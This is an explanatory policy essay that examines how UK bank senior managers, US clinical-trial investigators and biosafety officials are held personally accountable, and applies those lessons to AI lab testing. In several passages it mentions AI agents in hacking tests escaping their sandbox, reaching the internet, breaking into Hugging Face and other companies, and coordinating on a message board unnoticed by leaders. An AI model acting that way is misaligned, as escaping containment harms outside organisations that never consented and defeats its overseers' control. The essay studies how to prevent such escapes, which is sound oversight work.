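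Each senior manager has a statement of responsibilities, which sets out what that person answers for. Some duties come with the post. The operations chief, for example, answers for the firm's internal operations and technology. The regulators also publish a list of prescribed responsibilities, such as outsourcing and the firm's approach to whistleblowing, which the firm must assign to its senior managers. A second document, the management responsibilities map, describes how the whole firm is governed. Supervisors can use the two documents to check whether an important area has no owner, or has two who each assume the other is dealing with it.

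The certification part of the regime covers people below senior manager level who could do significant harm, such as traders and financial advisers. The firm, not the regulator, decides whether they are fit and proper, and must reassess them every year. When certified staff or senior managers change jobs, the new employer has to get references covering their conduct over the previous six years.

Conduct rules apply much more widely. Staff must act with integrity, use due skill and care, and be open and cooperative with regulators. Senior managers must also take reasonable steps to control their part of the business, make sure it complies with the rules and delegate sensibly. They must disclose anything the regulators would reasonably expect to hear about, so a senior manager who keeps quiet about a serious failure may commit a separate breach.

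Australia, Hong Kong and Singapore had similar systems by 2020, according to the PRA, and Ireland was preparing its own. Ireland's took effect in 2024, and Australia has since extended its rules from banks to insurers and pension funds.

### The duty of responsibility

Since May 2016, senior managers have also had a statutory duty of responsibility. A regulator can penalise a manager under this duty if it proves three things:

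1. The firm broke a regulatory rule.
2. The manager was responsible, at the time, for the activity in which the breach happened.
3. The manager did not take the steps that someone in that post could reasonably be expected to take to stop the breach from happening or continuing.

Suppose a bank has to answer customers' complaints within eight weeks and leaves 5,000 of them unanswered for six months. The bank has broken a rule whatever the manager in charge of complaints did, and its documents identify that manager. If the manager tracked the backlog every week, moved staff to work on it and told the board that more were needed, the regulator would struggle to prove a failure to take reasonable steps. If the manager never read the weekly figures, the regulator would have a good case.

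"Reasonable steps" is therefore a standard about effort and judgement, not results. It is less strict than the American food and drug rule under which a supermarket president was convicted largely because of his position. When applying the reasonable steps standard, the PRA may consider the firm's size and complexity and whether the manager arranged and monitored any delegation properly. Under its own guidance, the FCA will judge managers by what they knew or should have known at the time.

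The regulator has to prove all three elements on the balance of probabilities (more likely than not). Parliament passed a harsher rule in 2013, under which a manager would have been guilty once the regulator showed a breach in their area, unless the manager could prove that they had taken reasonable steps. The Treasury announced in October 2015 that it would drop this reversal of the burden of proof, and Parliament replaced it the following year, before regulators had used it against anyone.

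The Treasury dropped the presumption of guilt mainly because it had decided to extend the regime from banks to the whole financial industry, including many small firms, for which the presumption seemed disproportionate. Lawyers for the industry had also argued that the presumption might breach human rights law, and banks worried that it would put people off senior jobs. Opponents of the change thought the government had given in to the banks. The regulators said that little of substance would change, since managers would still have to meet the same standard.

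They were probably right about most cases, though not all. The statement of responsibilities usually settles whether the manager was responsible for the area, and a case against the firm may settle whether the firm broke the rules. That leaves the question of whether the manager took reasonable steps. A manager who did check will want records to show it, whoever has the burden of proof. The burden matters most when the records are thin and the evidence is evenly balanced, because the manager now wins such a case and would have lost it under the original law.

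### The fine on TSB's chief information officer

The regulators' standard is easier to judge from a real case. TSB, a British retail bank with about 5.2 million customers, had split from Lloyds in 2014 but still ran on Lloyds' computer systems. In 2015 the Spanish bank Banco de Sabadell bid to take over TSB, intending to move it onto a version of Sabadell's platform. That October TSB hired Carlos Abarca from Sabadell as its chief information officer. TSB gave Sabadell's IT subsidiaries, known as SABIS, the job of building and running the new platform. Abarca had been chief executive of the Spanish subsidiary, so he was now overseeing a supplier he used to run.

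TSB switched over on the weekend of 20 to 22 April 2018. The data moved successfully, but online, mobile and telephone banking began to fail almost at once, and all 550 branches had problems. According to the PRA's *Final Notice* (2023), the disruption affected 1.9 million customers and took until December to resolve fully. Going back to the Lloyds platform after the switch was essentially impossible.

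TSB had already made Abarca responsible in writing for its technology, for the design and management of the migration, and for the outsourcing relationship with SABIS, so nobody had to work out afterwards whose job it had been. TSB's risk register also listed him as the owner of the risk that the migration would destabilise the bank's operations.

The PRA found that Abarca had missed several steps. TSB had moved a few services early, including its mobile app and cash machines, and had problems with every one. An October 2017 report, which Abarca helped produce, found that testing had missed defects that caused some of the faults, and that recovery had been too slow. Abarca did not make sure that TSB then formally reassessed whether SABIS could handle the rest.

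He also accepted assurances that he should have questioned. SABIS depended on 85 subcontractors, and TSB had no direct contracts with them for this work. On 5 April 2018, about two weeks before the switch, SABIS wrote to Abarca that it was confident the platform would be ready. It said three of its four critical subcontractors had confirmed their own readiness, which they had done within about a day of being asked. Nearly all of these assurances came with caveats about unfinished tasks or tests, and to some extent they were predictions rather than reports of completed checks. Abarca did not find out whether SABIS had examined its subcontractors' claims critically, and did not ask for an updated letter once the remaining tests were over.

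TSB's board then relied on Abarca. On 17 April he signed a statement for the directors. Its only paragraph on SABIS ended, "I am satisfied that this confirmation can be relied upon." He did not attach the letter, and it was not in the board's papers. The next day, the directors considered the recommendation to go ahead.

The PRA concluded that this fell outside the range of reasonable responses for a chief information officer in his position. His fault was that he trusted a supplier's word too easily on something he was supposed to check. The PRA did not find that he had been dishonest or had broken the rules deliberately or recklessly, and it acknowledged that he had been instrumental in postponing the migration from its first planned date in November 2017. It set the fine at 15% of his annual income of about £777,000, or £116,600, and reduced it by 30% to £81,620 because he settled early.

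Regulators fined the bank separately, and far more than the executive. The PRA had fined TSB £18.9 million in December 2022, after a discount for settling. The FCA's penalty brought the total to £48.65 million, according to Credit Connect's *Former TSB Executive fined over Senior Manager conduct rule breach* (2023).

The TSB case is the nearest precedent for a lab that accepts an outside evaluator's assurance that a sandbox is sealed (neither Anthropic nor Irregular noticed that theirs was open). The PRA insisted that senior managers "cannot outsource their responsibilities" and that a proper contract with a supplier is not enough. It applied this even though TSB's supplier, SABIS, belonged to the same group, where trust might seem more natural. A lab manager following the same principle would ask the evaluator what it had tested, and ask again after any sign of trouble.

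The precedent has limits. Abarca settled, so no tribunal has tested the PRA's view of what was reasonable. The PRA fined him under the senior managers' conduct rule on compliance, not under the statutory duty of responsibility, although both depend on whether the manager took reasonable steps. More importantly, TSB had broken detailed rules on outsourcing. AI developers face almost no equivalent rules on containing a test, so a regulator that copied this system would often fail to prove even that the firm had done something wrong. The fine also came five years after the migration.

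### The shortage of cases

Critics often point out that regulators rarely penalise anyone under the regime. MoneyAge's *Only 34 FCA investigations made in four and a half years* (2020) gives figures that Bovill, a consultancy, obtained through a freedom of information request. Between March 2016 and September 2020, the FCA opened 34 investigations under the regime, closed 11 without action and imposed one fine. The fine was presumably the one imposed in 2018 on Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, who had tried to identify an anonymous whistleblower.

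The article compares these numbers with a total of almost 50,000 regulated firms. This exaggerates the problem, because about 48,000 of those firms had joined the regime only nine months before the count ended. Even so, one fine is a very small number for four and a half years. The PRA had opened investigations into 26 individuals since January 2016, and 16 were still open in late 2020. The PRA said the cases finished by then mainly concerned conduct under the older rules, because investigations take so long.

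The PRA responds to this criticism by saying that it never meant to rely mainly on enforcement. Its supervisors use the regime in ordinary meetings and letters, asking a bank to identify the senior manager responsible for fixing a particular risk. Sam Woods, who heads the PRA, said in 2018 that it would ask "which senior manager is on the hook" for each priority. A manager who expects this question has a reason to ask for regular reports, check what deputies are doing and keep a record of both.

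This reply is plausible, but the TSB case fits it poorly. The bank's executives had filled in an assurance checklist and stored the evidence in a virtual data room. Outside consultants had written more than 40 reports. The memo recommending the switch ran to 972 pages, and the executives' signed statements of readiness were identical except for Abarca's extra paragraph on SABIS. Despite all these documents, the board did not have the one letter that might have prompted a hard question. Managers who expect to defend themselves later will certainly produce documents, but some of these may serve mainly to protect the people who sign them.

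### The evidence on behaviour

Most of the detailed evidence on whether managers behave differently under the regime comes from the PRA's own evaluation. In early 2020 the PRA sent a voluntary survey to 140 banks and insurers, and 120 replied. One part went to the senior manager overseeing the regime at each firm, and the other went to the team that ran it day to day.

Of the senior managers who answered, 94% said the regime had meaningfully improved behaviour across the industry. Fewer (83%) saw an improvement in their own working practices and those of their immediate colleagues, while 14% saw no change. Most firms (94%) found that the regime had at least occasionally made it easier to hold individuals to account. Firms also described better handovers between senior staff and clearer responsibilities for boards, roughly as expected when responsibilities have to be written down.

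The survey's main weakness is probably that the respondents were people whose job was to make the regime work, and they were describing it to the regulator that supervises them. The PRA itself advised "a degree of caution" for this reason. Reid, in *Evaluating the outcomes of SMCR*, objects that the sample was less than a tenth of the 1,500 or so institutions the PRA regulates. That is probably a smaller problem, since 120 replies from 140 firms is a good response rate.

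It also cited a survey by the independent Banking Standards Board. The share of bank employees who agreed that their senior leaders take responsibility, especially when things go wrong, rose from 58% in 2016 to 66% in 2019. This is better evidence because the employees were not describing their own conduct. However, the set of banks and employees surveyed changed over the period, and attitudes might have improved anyway as the crisis receded.

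None of this measures whether banks took fewer bad risks or committed less misconduct. An econometric study would need to compare firms inside the regime with similar firms outside it. This is difficult because all banks joined on the same day in March 2016, three months before the Brexit referendum unsettled the whole industry, and most other firms joined in December 2019, just before the pandemic. The PRA's evaluation made no such comparison. It did have some hard data on pay. Firms reported nearly 400 events between 2014 and 2018 that led them to cut somebody's bonus, but the PRA could not show that the regime had increased the number.

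Some of the regime's effects may be harmful. Half the firms surveyed said the industry had become more risk-averse, and some partly blamed uncertainty about what they had to document. More caution may be welcome in a bank, but less so if it means managers avoid useful decisions. Recruitment seems to have suffered less than people feared. The regime had not caused 83% of firms any trouble in filling senior posts, though some found it harder to recruit from outside finance, including from technology.

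### Openness with regulators

A personal penalty might frighten people into hiding problems, and the figures on reporting are not reassuring. Firms must notify the regulators when they formally warn, suspend or dismiss someone, or cut their pay, for breaking the conduct rules. In about four and a half years, the PRA received 16 notifications about senior managers and 104 about certified staff, numbers it called modest given that there were roughly 7,850 senior manager roles.

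Bankers may have behaved well. But the duty to notify applies only when a firm takes formal disciplinary action, so a firm can avoid reporting someone by speaking to them informally instead of issuing a written warning. Employees have a reason to want this too, because a bad reference can follow them for six years. The PRA noticed that firms were nervous about hiring anyone with an adverse comment in their reference, and wondered whether some firms were using references in an "unnecessarily punitive" way. A junior employee who saw a colleague's career stall after admitting a mistake might well decide to say nothing.

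The regulators have shown that they can punish a senior manager more severely for misleading them than for making a poor decision. They fined Staley about £642,000 in the whistleblower case, but he kept his job at Barclays. In 2025 a tribunal upheld a ban on him from senior roles in finance, along with a fine of about £1.1 million, because he had allowed the bank to send the FCA a misleading letter about his relationship with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein.

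### The reforms of 2025 and 2026

The government wants to lighten the regime. It began consulting in July 2025 and, with the two regulators, aims to halve the burden on firms. Its response to the consultation, *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026), describes complaints that annual certification meant thousands of repeated assessments and that the certificate had become a formality. A minority of respondents disagreed, arguing that certification reinforces accountability among staff below the top level.

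The regulators began with changes that didn't need new legislation. The FCA's *PS26/6* (2026) covers, for example, criminal record checks, references and the rule that lets a stand-in fill a senior post for 12 weeks. Most of these changes took effect on 24 April 2026, and Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA and PRA finalise rules on SMCR Phase 1 reforms* (2026) gives dates in July and September for the rest.

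The larger changes depend on a bill that would repeal the statutory rules on certification and on statements of responsibilities, as A&O Shearman's *UK Financial Services and Markets Bill* explains. The regulators could still set their own requirements on both. The bill has passed the House of Lords. It was still in the Commons on 27 November, according to UK Parliament's *Financial Services and Markets Bill [HL]* (2026), apparently at committee stage.

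On 22 October the regulators proposed ways to use the freedom the bill would give them. EconoTimes' *UK Regulators Propose Ending Certification for About 139,000 People* (2026) reports that the FCA expects firms to save £229.9 million a year, about 53% of what the regime costs them. The consultation closes on 22 January 2027, and the new rules would probably apply from the second half of that year.

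| Part of the regime | Now | Proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of senior managers | Regulators approve appointments in advance, apart from short-term cover | For some posts, the firm would do the vetting and notify the regulators |
| Statement of responsibilities | Required by statute | Regulators would set the requirements in their own rulebooks |
| Certification | Firms certify staff in significant roles | Formal certification would end, but firms would still check that staff are suitable |
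| Reporting of conduct breaches | Firms report formal disciplinary action | For most staff below senior manager, firms would report only final written warnings and dismissals |
| Duty of responsibility | Regulator must prove all three elements | No change |

The proposals have drawn criticism, mostly about who gets into senior posts. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *FCA Senior Manager Reforms Could Open Door To Bad Apples* warn that replacing approval with notification could let unsuitable people through. One critic in the Lords, in Parallel Parliament's *Financial Services and Markets Bill [HL] Debate*, said the bill was part of a wider dismantling of the post-crisis reforms. EconoTimes reports that the FCA accepts it would have less information and fewer ways to prevent trouble, and that it is relying on senior managers' personal duties as one safeguard.

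After ten years, the government and regulators are trying to drop much of the checking of junior staff and some of the vetting, while keeping the named senior manager and the reasonable-steps test. They have a political reason to cut costs, so this doesn't prove that the remaining parts work. But it suggests that a new regime for another industry could start with those parts and leave out mass certification.

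### Senior managers and AI

The regulators have generally added responsibility for new technology to existing posts instead of creating new ones. By 2020, the PRA had issued guidance on senior managers' responsibility for algorithmic trading and crypto assets, and it said then that it wanted to limit the growth of such extra expectations. The FCA similarly said in 2024 that the existing regime already applied to firms' use of AI. Since that year, the PRA has expected larger banks to make one senior manager responsible for managing the risks of all the models they use, including AI models.

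The House of Commons Treasury Committee found this too vague, and in January 2026 it asked the FCA to spell out, by the end of the year, how much assurance it expects senior managers to have about the AI systems their firms use. Such assurance can be hard to get, because a bank's operations chief may have no practical way to inspect a model that another company built and hosts.

The regime covers the bank that uses an AI model, but not the lab that develops it, unless the lab is itself a regulated financial firm. If a bank installed an AI agent because the developer had assured it that the agent was safe, and the agent then disrupted customers' payments, the bank's senior manager might have to explain why it was reasonable to rely on that assurance. The regime would not require anyone at the developer to explain why they gave it.

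## How does a clinical trial make one investigator answer for the test?

A bank's senior manager answers for a whole area of the business for as long as they hold the post. Medicine has a narrower arrangement that covers a single test. Before giving patients an experimental drug in a trial, a doctor in the United States normally signs a form promising to run or supervise that trial personally. The organisation behind the drug has separate duties, and several outside bodies can halt the trial.

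A clinical trial looks closer to an AI evaluation than banking does. But in the best-known case, in which an 18-year-old volunteer died in 1999, regulators accused the investigator who had signed the form of ignoring his own stopping rule.

### Who does what in a trial

The sponsor is the company, university or individual that takes responsibility for the trial, and it usually owns the drug. Part 312 of the US drug regulations, available on the government's eCFR website, requires the sponsor to choose qualified investigators, tell them what it knows about the drug's risks and monitor their work. If it finds an investigator breaking the rules, it must promptly either get the investigator to comply, or remove them from the trial and tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

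The investigator runs the trial at one site, such as a hospital, and a large trial may have hundreds of sites. When a team does the work, the investigator is its responsible leader, usually called the principal investigator. The other doctors on the team are sub-investigators. *The Clinical Research Investigator* (2022), from ACRP, a professional body for trial staff, stresses that sub-investigators are not equivalent to the investigator.

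An ethics committee, known in the US as an institutional review board, must approve the trial before the first patient joins. It can later suspend or end its approval if patients suffer unexpected serious harm. The FDA has 30 days to object before a new drug's first trial begins, and it can order a halt, called a clinical hold, at any time.

Some trials also have a data monitoring board, made up of independent experts who review the results as they come in. The board can recommend stopping the trial, but the sponsor normally makes the decision. The board is also a slow safeguard. *Enhancing the Protection of Human Subjects* (2000), written by advisers to the US National Institutes of Health, notes that these boards traditionally oversee single large, late-stage trials and meet only several times a year.

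Sponsors often hire a contractor to do part of their job. Under the US rules, they must describe in writing each duty they hand over, and any duty missing from the document stays with the sponsor. A contractor that fails to carry out a duty it accepted is subject to the same regulatory action as a sponsor. A rule like this would have settled whether Anthropic or Irregular had to check for the open internet connection. If Anthropic counted as the sponsor and the contract didn't mention the check, Anthropic would have been responsible for it.

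### What the investigator promises

The investigator's promises are in a document called Form FDA 1572, which the sponsor must collect before the investigator starts. The person signing commits to:

- follow the protocol (the trial's approved written plan) and notify the sponsor before changing it, except to protect patients
- personally conduct or supervise the trial
- make sure that patients give informed consent and that an ethics committee reviews the work
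- report adverse events to the sponsor, and unexpected problems that put people at risk to the ethics committee
- read and understand what the sponsor has written about the drug's risks
- make sure that everyone helping with the trial knows their own obligations.

The form also names the sub-investigators and warns that a wilfully false statement is a crime.

The investigator can delegate most of the work but not the duty to supervise it. A nurse can take the blood samples, and a colleague who answers to the investigator can examine the patients or give them the drug. If the nurse skips a safety test for a month, the investigator has to explain why nobody noticed.

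The international guideline on good clinical practice, ICH E6(R3), takes the same approach. Regulators and drug industry bodies agreed this version in January 2025, and it has applied in the EU since that July. Under the guideline, investigators may delegate tasks but keep ultimate responsibility, and should supervise more closely where a mistake would do more harm to patients or to the reliability of the data. A sponsor that hires a contractor also remains ultimately responsible for the work.

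### One serious adverse event, step by step

A serious adverse event is one that kills someone, threatens their life, puts or keeps them in hospital, or causes lasting disability or a birth defect. Doctors can also count events that needed treatment to prevent one of these outcomes. Suppose a woman in a trial of a new arthritis drug arrives at hospital with liver failure, which nobody has previously linked to the drug.

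| Step | Who acts | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital staff tell the investigator | Anyone on the trial team | Set by the protocol, often 24 hours |
| The investigator tells the sponsor and assesses whether the drug could be the cause | Investigator | Immediately |
| The investigator tells the ethics committee about an unexpected problem that puts people at risk | Investigator | Promptly |
| The sponsor tells the FDA, if the drug may have caused an unexpected reaction that was fatal or life-threatening | Sponsor | 7 calendar days after first hearing of it |
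| The sponsor sends a safety report to the FDA and every investigator testing the drug | Sponsor | 15 calendar days after deciding that the event qualifies |
| The sponsor ends the trial, if it decides that the risk is unreasonable and significant | Sponsor | As soon as possible, and within 5 working days of deciding to stop |

The investigator must report a patient's liver failure even if convinced that heavy drinking caused it, because the sponsor may have heard of three other cases that week, while the investigator has seen only the one at their hospital. The sponsor then decides which reports to send urgently to the FDA, which requires urgent notice only of events that are serious, unexpected and possibly caused by the drug.

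Outcomes that the trial exists to measure are an exception. In a trial that counts deaths from heart disease, investigators report deaths on the schedule in the protocol. If something suggests that the drug itself killed a patient, such as a fatal allergic reaction, they must report it immediately. AI testers could make the same distinction. A hacking test sets out to measure whether the model can break into machines inside the sandbox, so testers wouldn't need to report those break-ins urgently, but they would need to report immediately if the model reached a machine outside it.

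### What happens to investigators who break the rules

The FDA has acted against investigators who broke their promise to supervise their trials personally. It usually starts with a warning letter, which it publishes. Tate, writing for the research ethics association PRIM&R, describes four letters that cited investigators for this failure.

A more serious penalty is disqualification, which bars someone from running trials of any product the FDA regulates. The FDA must show that the investigator repeatedly or deliberately broke the rules or submitted false information. An investigator should therefore be safe from disqualification after one honest mistake, but not after repeated ones. This threshold is more forgiving than the UK's reasonable-steps test for senior managers, under which one bad lapse can be enough. The investigator can reply in writing or at an informal meeting, then ask for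 a hearing. A disqualified investigator can later be reinstated after giving adequate assurances.

Prosecutors tend to step in when there is fraud. Anne Kirkman Campbell, an Alabama doctor, invented patients in a trial of the antibiotic Ketek and was sentenced in 2004 to 57 months in prison.

Few investigators face any of this. The FDA usually disqualifies at most a handful of people a year, and the US health department's inspector general estimated in 2007 that the FDA had inspected only about 1% of trial sites between 2000 and 2005. Investigators therefore have little reason to expect an inspection, though they may still behave well because they signed a personal promise or because sponsors monitor them.

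### The death of Jesse Gelsinger

Jesse Gelsinger had a mild form of a rare liver disorder that lets ammonia build up in the blood. In 1999 he joined a gene-therapy trial at the University of Pennsylvania that used a disabled virus to carry a working gene into the liver. The trial was designed to find a safe dose, and he did not expect to benefit. His father, Paul Gelsinger, told a Senate hearing that the family had understood that the worst outcome would be a week of flu-like symptoms (U.S. Senate, *Gene therapy*, 2000). Doctors gave Jesse the virus on 13 September, and he died four days later after a massive immune reaction.

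He was the 18th and last patient. The protocol required the trial to halt if even one patient had a toxic reaction of Grade III (severe) or higher. In a formal notice to James Wilson, who headed the university's gene-therapy institute, the FDA (2002) alleged that the trial had continued after two earlier patients had reactions of that grade, with signs of liver damage.

In the notice, the FDA also accuses Wilson of misinforming the ethics committees. In 1997 he reported "0" patients with adverse effects, although all three treated by then had had mild or moderate reactions. In August 1999, a month before Gelsinger's treatment, he told the university's committee that no serious adverse effects had occurred and that all participants had "remained well." The FDA said he had left out several Grade III reactions from the previous year. It also said he never amended the consent form to mention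 that monkeys given this virus or related ones had developed a dangerous clotting disorder.

One charge seems to concern Gelsinger. Wilson had agreed with the FDA that any man would be the third patient at a given dose, because men with the disorder can be more fragile. The notice describes a man enrolled second at the highest dose, as Gelsinger was.

Wilson argued in part that he had delegated much of the recruitment and care of patients. He described himself as the trial's sponsor, responsible for overseeing compliance. The FDA replied that he had signed Form 1572 and attended the meetings about patients and changes to the protocol, so he was "the responsible leader of the investigational team."

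The roles were muddled. According to Steinbrook's *The Gelsinger Case*, the principal investigator was a surgeon, Steven Raper, and Wilson was both a co-investigator and the sponsor. The university said that Wilson had no part in treating patients or obtaining their consent. Wilson's signature on the form gave the FDA a strong answer to that argument, but the rules would have worked better if they had made the argument unnecessary.

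Wilson's two roles also weakened a safeguard, because a sponsor is supposed to monitor the investigator and the FDA was holding Wilson to both sets of duties. He and his family also owned 30% of Genovo, a company that held rights to his discoveries and gave his institute more than $4 million a year. A university committee had reviewed this conflict of interest in 1995 and let the arrangement continue with limits on his control of the company.

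The FDA shut down the institute's trials in January 2000. Gelsinger's family sued that September and settled within two months for an undisclosed sum. Disqualification proceedings against Wilson began in November 2000, but the case did not end until February 2005, when the Justice Department reached civil settlements with Wilson, Raper, a third researcher and two institutions. Wilson accepted restrictions on his human research for five years, according to Distillations, a history of science magazine, and the university paid the government a little over $500,000. He did not admit wrongdoing, so the FDA's charges remain allegations. Before the settlements, another company bought Genovo, and Wilson received stock worth about $13.5 million.

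### The reports that never reached the NIH

Gelsinger's doctors reported his death immediately. The NIH, which funded much of the country's gene therapy and had its own reporting rules, then asked other researchers using the same type of virus for their safety data. Senator Bill Frist told the hearing on 2 February 2000 that the replies included 652 serious adverse events that the NIH had never heard about. The Cancer Letter's *Republican Contenders Slam FDA Decision In Care Of Boy* (2000) puts the total at 691 events in 93 trials, so investigators had reported only 39, about 6%, on time.

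More reports arrived over the next month, and by March the NIH had 970, according to its *Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee Minutes of Meeting* (2000). Of these, 85 (9%) were serious, unexpected and possibly linked to the treatment, and only Gelsinger's death was definitely linked to it. Most of the patients were already very ill, so the unreported events were mainly effects of cancer and other diseases. Investigators had still broken the rule, which required them to report every serious event so that they wouldn't decide which ones mattered.

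The NIH wanted investigators to report all serious events to it directly and at once, while the FDA wanted sponsors to report a much smaller group. An investigator could have told the sponsor everything and still have failed to tell the NIH, so we can't conclude that 94% of events were hidden from every regulator. Some members of the NIH's advisory group thought the double system created confusion.

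Investigators could less easily claim that they didn't know the rule. Patterson (2000), in *Statement of Amy Patterson, M.D*, told senators that her NIH office had sent every investigator a personal letter about the duty to report. The NIH could also suspend funding to the project or to all such research at the institution. In California Healthline's *GENE THERAPY*, the bioethicist LeRoy Walters blames the NIH gene-therapy committee's loss of its power to approve trials, after which, he argues, researchers stopped taking it seriously. Patterson answered that the committee's role had no bearing on the duty to report. That is true, but it doesn't show that researchers still cared about the duty.

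Investigators reported far more once people were watching. They sent the NIH 103 unprompted reports in all of 1999 and 464 in roughly the first ten weeks of 2000, a weekly rate more than 20 times higher. Some of the 2000 reports may have been a backlog of older events. Committee members were already worried that important reports would get lost among the rest, and one said most people would classify almost everything as "possibly" related. The NIH ended its separate reporting rules for gene-therapy trials in 2019, leaving the FDA as the main federal agency receiving the reports.

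Investigators also miss side effects without hiding them. *Symptomatic Toxicities Experienced During Anticancer Treatment* (Di Maio et al., 2015) compared doctors' records with questionnaires from 1,090 patients in three cancer trials. When patients reported a side effect such as nausea or diarrhoea, doctors had failed to record it in 41% to 74% of cases, depending on the side effect. For side effects that patients described as severe, the range was 13% to 50%. These were mostly not serious adverse events in the legal sense, so the study doesn't show doctors breaking the urgent reporting rule. But it suggests that some under-reporting happens because nobody asks the right question, and threatening the investigator wouldn't necessarily fix that.

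### Protocols and stopping rules for AI tests

The protocol may be the most useful thing for AI labs to copy. It requires someone to decide in advance, when there is less pressure to carry on, what counts as a reason to stop. One haemophilia trial before the NIH committee in March 2000 would have stopped if two patients' levels of a liver enzyme doubled, or if one patient had a Grade III reaction. A hacking test could have an equally simple rule that every run stops if an agent gains control of any machine outside the sandbox. With that rule, OpenAI's on-call staff would not have had to make their own judgement on 27 June.

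There should also be a rule for restarting a test. If two patients in the Pennsylvania trial had moderate reactions, the protocol required a pause until the researchers, two ethics committees and the FDA had all accepted an explanation. When OpenAI restarted its tests on 7 July, nobody outside the company had to agree. The trial rules also make it easier to reduce a risk than to increase one, because an investigator can change the protocol at once to remove an immediate hazard but needs the ethics committee's approval for other changes.

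If the FDA was right, Gelsinger's case shows that written rules are not enough, because the person with the most to gain from continuing was able to pass a stopping point and tell the committees that all was well. An AI lab has a similar problem because it usually owns the model, runs the test and wants to release the product, which in effect makes it both sponsor and investigator. A test lead who signed something like Form 1572 would be easier to identify afterwards, but someone independent would still need to receive warnings about the test.

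AI labs can run too many tests for anyone to approve each one. The Pennsylvania trial treated 18 people in about two years, whereas Anthropic's first review covered 141,006 test runs. A committee that tried to approve every run would soon be signing without reading. A single protocol could instead cover a series of similar runs, such as all 122 runs of AISI's cyber challenge. Software would have to apply most of the stopping rules, and a person would be responsible for checking that it worked.

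Medicine's reporting deadlines are also too slow for AI tests. A trial sponsor has seven days to tell a regulator about a life-threatening reaction. OpenAI opened its security incident on 5 July, so the same deadline would have fallen on 12 July, in the middle of the break-in at Hugging Face.

The comparison is weakest on consent. Patients agree to take part in a trial, and much of the system exists to make sure that they understand the risk and can leave. Hugging Face and the companies that Anthropic's models entered hadn't agreed to take part in a test, and a lab can't ask permission from every organisation that an escaped agent might attack. Someone reviewing an AI test would therefore have to think mainly about outsiders, which is not an ethics committee's usual job. Gene-therapy trials also needed approval from a biosafety committee, which checked how the researchers would contain the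 virus, because it might otherwise have infected people who had never consented.

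## How does biosafety divide responsibility between the scientist and the institution?

American biosafety rules deal with much the same problem as a hacking test, which is how to let people work with something dangerous while keeping it contained. Under these rules, a scientist runs the experiment and controls it from day to day, while other people at the institution check the containment and can refuse to allow the work.

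The strictest rules cover select agents, the viruses, bacteria and toxins that the US government considers a severe threat to people, animals or crops. They include anthrax bacteria, Ebola virus and ricin. A laboratory that wants to keep or use them must register with the Federal Select Agent Program, which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Department of Agriculture run jointly. At the end of 2024, the program had 230 registered institutions, and 8,902 people had permission to handle the agents.

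### The responsible official

An institution can't register without naming a responsible official. eCFR's *Select Agents and Toxins* (2005) defines this official as the person with "the authority and control to ensure compliance." The official must be able to act on the institution's behalf and must work on site to respond quickly to incidents. They must make sure someone inspects every registered room at least once a year, records any problems and fixes them. They must also give staff the number of an anonymous government hotline, which staff can use if the official is at fault.

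A deputy can stand in when the official is away. If the official leaves, the institution must tell the government immediately, and it can keep using the agents only if it appoints a government-approved successor. An AI lab under an equivalent rule would have to stop its hacking tests whenever nobody held the post.

The responsible official must have real authority. The Federal Select Agent Program's guidance on the role gives an example of a failed inspection in which senior leaders had not appointed an official with the authority to act and speak for the institution. A university that gave the job to a junior safety officer and let professors ignore them would itself be breaking the rules.

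Everyone with access to the agents, including the official, needs a security clearance that lasts up to three years. The FBI searches its records for reasons to exclude the person, such as a serious criminal conviction. In 2024 it identified 18 people whom the program then barred. The check doesn't cover whether someone is careful or competent, so the institution has to handle training separately.

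Staff with access must tell the responsible official immediately about any of the following:

- a lost or compromised key or password
- a suspicious person or activity
- a theft, loss or release of an agent
- signs that someone has altered the inventory or usage records
- a lost computer or drive with information that could help someone get hold of an agent.

This duty might have helped OpenAI, where two groups noticed the agents' message board but the leaders handling the July compromise didn't hear from either. If both groups had been required to tell the same person, that person would have had a much better chance of seeing the pattern.

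### What counts as a release

The institution must report a theft or loss to the government and the police by phone, fax or email as soon as it discovers it, and send a full form within seven days. This applies even if it has already found the missing material. The same deadlines apply to a release, but the institution doesn't have to tell the police. A release means that a worker has been exposed to the agent or the agent has got past the main barriers of the containment area.

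The duty to report applies even if nobody falls ill, which is a much lower threshold than the one in California's SB 53. A similar rule for AI tests would probably have required OpenAI to report by 27 June, and perhaps in May, when agents first reached the internet.

Both individuals and institutions can be fined for breaking the rules. Congress set the maximum at $250,000 for a person and $500,000 for an institution, and has since let those limits rise with inflation.

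### The investigator, the biosafety officer and the committee

The NIH Guidelines cover a wider range of work, much of it far less dangerous than anthrax. They apply to institutions that receive NIH money and do research with engineered genetic material. As in a clinical trial, a principal investigator leads the project and is responsible for following the safety rules. The investigator trains and supervises the staff and corrects unsafe practices, but needs approval from an institutional biosafety committee before starting certain experiments.

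The committee has at least five members, two of whom must have no other connection with the institution. Members can't review their own projects. Institutions that do higher-risk or large-scale work must also appoint a biosafety officer, who sits on the committee, inspects laboratories and advises investigators.

| Role | Daily control of the work | Independence from the project | Power to stop it |
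|---|---|---|---|
| Principal investigator | Yes | None | Can stop at any moment |
| Biosafety officer | No, but inspects and advises | Works for the institution, not the project | Depends on the institution's own rules |
| Biosafety committee | No | Includes outsiders; members sit out their own projects | Can refuse approval, and at many institutions can suspend work |
| Responsible official (select agents only) | No, but must be on site | Works for the institution | Has authority to enforce the select agent rules |
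| Federal Select Agent Program | No | Outside the institution | Can suspend or revoke registration, after which work must stop at once |

Neither the investigator nor the committee could do the whole job alone. The investigator knows which freezer is unreliable and which student is careless, and can act within seconds. But the investigator also wants the results, and might lose a publication or a grant by pausing. A committee member loses little by saying no, but might visit the laboratory only once a year. The committee also depends heavily on what the investigator tells it, and inadequate reporting was one of the alleged failures in the trial that killed Jesse Gelsinger.

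The responsible official is more present than a committee but less independent. The select agent rules require the official to have authority, but not to be independent of the people who run the research. A university could give the post to its vice-president for research, whose other job is to bring in grants. An AI lab could make the same mistake by giving the equivalent post to an executive who is also responsible for releasing the next model on time.

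Under the current guidelines, institutions must report significant accidents and violations to NIH within 30 days. NIH (2026) lists exceptions that need an immediate report, including any potential exposure in a laboratory at the two highest of the four biosafety levels. A scientist there who finds a torn glove may therefore have to report it immediately, even if it turns out that nothing got through.

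### The latest figures

The Federal Select Agent Program says it received 273 reports of releases, nine of losses and none of thefts in 2024. None of the releases made anyone ill. The program also says that since it began in 2003, no laboratory worker has died and no member of the public has fallen ill from work with select agents in the laboratories it regulates.

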